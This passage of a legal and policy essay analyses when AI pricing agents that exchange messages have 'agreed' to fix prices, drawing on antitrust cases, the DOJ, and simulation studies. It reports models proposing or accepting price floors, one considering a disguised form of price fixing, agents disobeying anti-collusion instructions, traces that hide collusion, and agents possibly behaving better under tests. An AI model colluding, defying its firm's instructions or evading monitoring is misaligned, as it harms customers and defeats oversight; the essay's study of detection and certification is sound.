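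The point about independence is also weaker here. A and B still chose their agents separately, but each agent set Monday's price after hearing from the other, so the prices were not independent. Two firms that hired their sales managers separately could not use that as a defence if the managers then fixed prices. Harrington's argument now rests only on the fact that no person at either firm had an understanding with anyone at the other. Whether the agents had one depends on what counts as an agreement.

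### What "agreed" would have to mean

The first account treats an agreement as a shared mental state, which judges call a "meeting of minds". If Searle is right, the two agents have no such state on a demanding reading, whatever they write. Asil and Wollmann, in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, answer with Alan Turing's argument that people can't look into one another's minds, so they judge whether someone else is thinking from words and conduct, and should judge a machine on the same evidence. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and a judge in a price-fixing case is unlikely to settle it.

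On a less demanding reading, the agents agreed if each expected the other to charge 20 and planned accordingly. Even this test can be hard to apply to a language model, because the software may start the model afresh for every decision. The run that wrote "agreed" on Friday and the run that set the price on Monday share an expectation only if something carried it over, such as a saved note.

Companies present a similar difficulty, and some American courts have handled it by combining what different employees know. Asil and Wollmann describe a 1987 case about a bank that failed to report cash transactions above $10,000. One employee had handled several cheques that together exceeded the limit, another knew the reporting rule, and nobody knew both. The court attributed their combined knowledge to the bank. A court could likewise combine Friday's run with Monday's. But not every appeals court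 accepts this method, and, as Asil and Wollmann note, it works better for knowledge than for purposes, because combining two innocent purposes doesn't produce a guilty one.

Contract law avoids these problems by looking at outward assent. If a reasonable observer would take B's reply as acceptance, B has accepted, whatever it privately intended. Asil and Wollmann quote a leading antitrust treatise that applies the same principle to agreements under the Sherman Act. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 US states have adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to its drafters, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. On this account, A and B had an agreement as soon as B's agent replied.

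However, the statute solved a different problem. It stops a shop from disowning an order that its website accepted, which protects the customer who relied on it. Nobody in a cartel needs that protection, since A could never sue B for charging 19. Asil and Wollmann want courts to be as pragmatic as the statute because the harm to customers is the same whether a person or a machine accepted. That is a good reason to reach the same result, but it comes from the purpose of competition law and has little to do with contract law.

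Outward assent should also count only when whoever accepts has the authority to change prices, as Asil and Wollmann require. If B's customer-service chatbot replies "agreed" to A's proposal, but the system that sets B's prices never receives the proposal, the exchange poses no threat.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offers a third account, in which people who agree make a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone, and each owes it to the other to do their part. If two people agree to walk together and one wanders off without a word, the other is entitled to object. This entitlement does not depend on the law or on whether the agreement is a good one, which may be why cartel members resent cheats even though they know no court will help them.

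On Gilbert's account, if B cuts its price to 19 when the two sellers have only been watching each other, A may retaliate but has no grounds for complaint. After Friday's messages, A's agent could complain, "you said 20". A court could treat that complaint as evidence of more than parallel pricing. It is less clear who would be bound. An agent can write a complaint or an apology, but it loses nothing when a rival rebukes it, and its next run may have no record of the promise. The firms last longer and have something to lose, but their managers never committed them to anything.

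On a behavioural account, the exchange is an agreement if it changes what each agent does and expects. Investigators could test for a change in action by rerunning Monday's decision without Friday's messages. To test expectations, they could show A's agent a price of 19 from B, with and without the messages. If the agent treats that price as a broken promise with the messages and as ordinary competition without them, the messages have changed what it expects. Neither test requires a theory of machine minds. Harrington also defines collusion by behaviour, as the use of strategies that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. His definition would include agents that never communicated, so an account of agreement has to add that the exchange caused the change in what the agents do and expect.

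But under the behavioural account, two agents that exchanged promises did not agree if they would have charged 20 anyway, so outward assent is the best test when an agent has written "agreed". The behavioural account is more useful when an agent followed a proposal without replying, because there is no assent to read.

### Whether agents keep their word

Whether a model's promise constrains its later behaviour matters for both Gilbert's account and the behavioural one. The vending-machine simulations give mixed evidence. Claude Opus 4.6's cartel did raise the price of water, but Claude Opus 5 repeatedly broke truces, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately undercut its own price floor by a cent.

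These failures do not show that the promises were empty, since members of human cartels also cheat. Sol's price makes most sense if it expected the others to keep to the price floor, so the agreement seems to have influenced even the agent that broke it. Counts of broken truces also mean little without the number of truces each model made and how much it stood to gain by breaking them.

Keeping a promise is weak evidence of agreement in a repeated market, because an agent that charges the promised price may only be avoiding a price war. A better test would use a market that opens once, so that nobody can retaliate. Some pairs of agents would promise each other to charge a high price, while others would discuss something irrelevant. Researchers would also vary how much an agent could gain by undercutting. If the agents that had promised charged more than the others, the promise itself would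 have raised their prices.

### A model that accepts a rival's offer

Asil and Wollmann apply the law to an exchange between one agent and one person. The manager of firm A leaves pricing to a language model that can send e-mail. The model e-mails the manager of firm B, perhaps without A's manager knowing, to propose that both firms raise prices by 20 per cent. B's manager accepts. The two firms are separate, and price fixing is illegal whether or not its effects are proved, so the only doubts are whether there was an agreement and, for a criminal case, whether there was intent.

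They argue that the model and B's manager have a "unity of purpose", a phrase from a 1946 U.S. Supreme Court decision, because both do best by maximising joint profit. By that reasoning, filling stations that have never communicated would also have a unity of purpose, since any two sellers could gain by raising prices together. Each seller would gain even more by breaking an agreement that the other kept. The argument therefore rests on the exchange of an offer and an acceptance, and the common interest adds little.

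They questioned ChatGPT in July 2023 for evidence that a model could take part in such an exchange. They told it that it was a pricing program meant to maximise a company's profits, and asked which strategy it would adopt in a market with two sellers. It chose a "Collusive Pricing Strategy". They then introduced themselves as the competitor's manager, said that both companies would benefit from a 20 per cent increase, and asked for a yes or a no, and ChatGPT accepted.

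This reverses the roles in their own example, since the person proposed and the model accepted. The results also varied between sessions. In one, ChatGPT replied that it had no authority to make decisions, and in another it recommended negotiating without breaking antitrust law. No market was running and the model never set a price, so the test shows only that a model can generate text accepting a proposal. Vending-Bench Arena has since provided better evidence, because its agents proposed prices unprompted and could act on the answers.

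On intent, Asil and Wollmann rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gypsum* decision, under which knowing an act's probable consequences can be enough for criminal liability. When they asked ChatGPT about collusion, it answered that collusion raises prices, harms consumers, and is illegal and unethical in most places. They compare the model to a psychopath, who knows the rules without caring about them and is still criminally responsible. But a correct answer about collusion does not show that the model used that knowledge when it accepted the offer. A reasoning trace from the moment of the decision is stronger evidence, and in its trace Claude Fable 5 wrote that price fixing was illegal before it considered a disguised version.

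A model cannot pay a fine, so Asil and Wollmann assign its liability to the firm, as the law does with employees who act in the course of their work. They treat the model as an "artificial agent" that can break the law on a firm's behalf but has no rights of its own. B's manager could go to prison, and so could A's manager, but A's only with the necessary intent.

Their example is easier than the one with two agents because it includes a guilty person, B's manager. Their reasoning about outward assent extends easily to two agents, a case the contract statute expressly covers. But the two-agent case depends much more on their reasoning about intent, because without the manager the only knowledge of the price-fixing is in the two models.

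### Where the Justice Department looks for intent

In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, asked what changes when a conspirator uses an autonomous agent to coordinate with other conspirators or their agents. He answered that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". In his view, what matters is what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, so a defendant cannot end the inquiry by saying that the model did it. He added that he was not previewing a theory for charging anyone.

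This formula easily covers a manager who tells an agent to fix prices, because the manager has used a new tool. It also covers a manager who finds Friday's messages in a log and leaves the agent running. The government would not have to show that the second manager knew price fixing was a crime because, as Glad explains, the Sherman Act requires only that the conduct was intentional.

Glad's formula gives no clear answer about managers who never learned of the collusion, because they decided to rely on an agent but not to contribute to a cartel. Asil and Wollmann would find the missing intent in the model, whereas Glad looks for it in people. A prosecutor who followed Glad's formula strictly would have no criminal case until someone at the firm knew enough. Customers could still sue, because a civil claim requires an agreement for which the firm is responsible, but not criminal intent.

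### When a firm answers for somebody else's conduct

In Europe, the nearest precedent on responsibility concerns a human contractor. In *VM Remonts* (2016), three firms bid for a public contract in Latvia. One of them, PK, drafted its own bid and passed it to an outside adviser, who was also preparing the other two firms' bids and used PK's as a reference. According to the law firm Noerr, he set one rival bid 5 per cent below PK's and the other 5 per cent below that. A Latvian court cleared PK. On appeal, the country's supreme court asked the European Court of Justice whether a firm is liable for a contractor's conduct that, in the words of Steptoe's summary, it neither authorised nor was aware of.

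The European Court of Justice distinguished contractors from employees. A firm answers automatically for what its employees do, as Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law* (2016) explains. An independent contractor is a separate business, and the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes the court's conclusion that its acts "cannot automatically be attributed" to a client. Global Compliance News (2016) lists three situations in which the client is nonetheless liable:

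- The contractor was in fact working under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew of the anti-competitive aim and meant to contribute to it.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

For this purpose, software that B runs for itself is more like an employee than a contractor. The court treated the adviser separately because he ran an independent business, but B's agent has no business of its own. If B instead buys a pricing service whose vendor operates the agent, the vendor is a separate business and the three conditions apply. Even then, B may be directing the agent if B writes the instructions and can change them at will.

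A vendor that serves both sellers could put B in PK's position. The agent it runs for A might look up the price B's agent is about to charge and set A's price to match, without anyone at B approving or suspecting it. B would then have a good defence, unless it knew that the vendor handled its rivals' prices and could have foreseen that this might happen.

The outcome of many such cases will probably depend on what the firm could have foreseen, which changes as evidence accumulates. Harrington's managers could plausibly say in 2018 that they had no idea what their programs would do. A firm that now gives a language model an e-mail account and tells it to maximise profit has less excuse, because in published simulations several models have used that freedom to propose or accept minimum prices.

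### Two firms that forbade it

Suppose both firms had instructed their agents to "never agree prices with a competitor", and the agents exchanged Friday's messages anyway. The firms would seem to have done what the law requires, but their customers would still pay 20 and the firms would keep the extra profit.

If courts treat the agents like employees, the instruction does not help the firms. Harrington quotes a 1983 American appeals court decision that a corporation can be criminally responsible for its employees' antitrust violations even if they acted against "corporate policy or express instructions". The European rule for employees also makes liability automatic. If a vendor ran the agents, the instruction would count in the firms' favour, since it suggests that the firms neither directed the conduct nor accepted the risk. It would count for much less if the firms knew from their own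 tests that the agents often ignored it.

A firm cannot threaten a model with dismissal or prison, but it otherwise has far more control over an agent than over a sales manager. It can block messages from competitors, keep a copy of everything the agent writes, and test the instruction a thousand times before relying on it. Treating the agent like a disobedient employee is therefore less harsh than it may seem. If the instruction were a complete defence, firms would have a reason to write it and then check nothing. Asil and Wollmann warn that users might deliberately stay ignorant of what their software does, keeping the profit while avoiding the knowledge that would make them liable.

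These considerations support making both firms compensate their customers, but not imprisoning anyone, because the human decision that matters under Glad's formula was not to collude. Whether to impose a criminal fine on the firms is harder to decide. Asil and Wollmann's reasoning would allow one based on the information the models had, but a court would then have to attribute knowledge to a firm when none of its employees knew and its written instruction was not to collude. Ordering compensation doesn't require attributing knowledge to the firm, and it already removes the profit, especially in the United States, where private plaintiffs can claim three times their loss.

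### Logs, instructions and reasoning traces

Glad expects software to make cartels easier to prove because the paper trail "multiplies". Systems record every automated bid, log every query to a model and timestamp every changed setting. More people are likely to know about the system than about a traditional cartel, including engineers, data scientists and the staff who sold it, and any of them might report it. In January 2026 the Department paid its first reward to an antitrust whistleblower, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online auctions of used vehicles.

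A log containing Friday's two messages would give a court nearly all the proof it needed that A and B had agreed. But two agents can fix a price without anyone noticing, and then no engineer can report it. The log helps only if the firm keeps it and somebody reads it. Reading it carries a legal risk, because once a manager knows about the agreement, carrying on could be a crime. The Department's leniency programme still gives the firm a reason to look promptly, because it can protect the first company to report a cartel from conviction, and a rival may report first.

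Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, are much less optimistic about proof. They used the same market as Fish and colleagues, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-profit price of 1.92. The researchers set both first-round prices within 5 cents of the competitive price. Two agents running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 then set prices for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices but exchanged no messages. The researchers ran each set of instructions 20 times.

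Agents instructed to maximise long-run profit charged 1.67 on average and gained 44 per cent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. Telling them that the government was monitoring their behaviour and thoughts lowered the average price to 1.57, but telling them to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion raised it to 1.90.

Riemer and colleagues present this as collusion that persists despite a contrary instruction. The profits do not support so strong a reading. With that instruction, the agents gained 19 per cent of the extra profit, with a margin of error of 28 points either way, so they may have earned no more than competing sellers would. They seem to have become worse at pricing, and the researchers themselves describe them as less rational. Customers were worse off all the same. Other models responded quite differently in the same market:

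| Model | Average price, told to maximise profit | Average price, also told to avoid collusion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (Riemer and colleagues) | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| GPT-5.4 (Riemer and colleagues) | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5-mini (Keppo and colleagues) | 2.31 | 1.04 |

One model raised its price, one moved to the competitive price, and one cut its price almost to cost. So although a written prohibition is good evidence of what a firm wanted, it is poor evidence of what its agent did. To judge whether the prohibition was a serious precaution, a court should ask whether the firm tested it on the model it used.

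Riemer and colleagues also report that the agents' reasoning traces did not reveal how collusive their pricing was. If that holds for larger models, a harmless-looking trace does not prove that an agent didn't collude. Traces can still help prove an agreement, and are more useful for that than for disproving one. Fish and colleagues changed agents' prices by rewriting their plans, so what a model writes to itself can influence what it charges. A trace in which an agent works out how to make a proposal look innocent is as damaging as a manager's note to the same effect. However, a firm may have only summaries of its agents' reasoning, because some model providers don't give customers the full text.

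The Department's optimism and the doubts of Riemer and colleagues mostly concern different cases. When agents write "agreed", a court can read the log without knowing what went on inside the model. Agents that only watch prices leave no such messages, and their traces may not make up for the missing evidence, but American and European law would usually permit their conduct even if the traces were clear. The doubts matter most for ambiguous messages, such as a remark about price wars that one agent sends just before both raise their prices. If a trace can't show whether the recipient took the remark as a proposal, investigators have to rely on the timing and on rerunning the agent without the message.

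Harrington foresaw part of this difficulty. He proposed banning certain pricing algorithms and, much as Sethi suggests, proving a violation by reading the code or testing the program. Riemer and colleagues conclude that testing is the only one of these methods that remains for language models. They want agents to pass such tests before firms may use them to set prices. The tests would have to stay secret, change often, run each agent against varied rivals, and apply only to a fixed set of instructions. An agent might still recognise the test and behave better than it would in a real market, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars, until 2015, detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

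For agents that can send e-mail, tests that measure only prices would miss the conduct that competition law most clearly forbids. A tester would also have to play a competitor who proposes charging 20, and record whether the agent refuses, accepts, or follows the proposal without replying. The results would also be useful in court. A firm could hardly claim that it did not foresee Friday's reply if it had seen its agent accept such offers in tests, but its claim would be much stronger if it had seen a thousand refusals.
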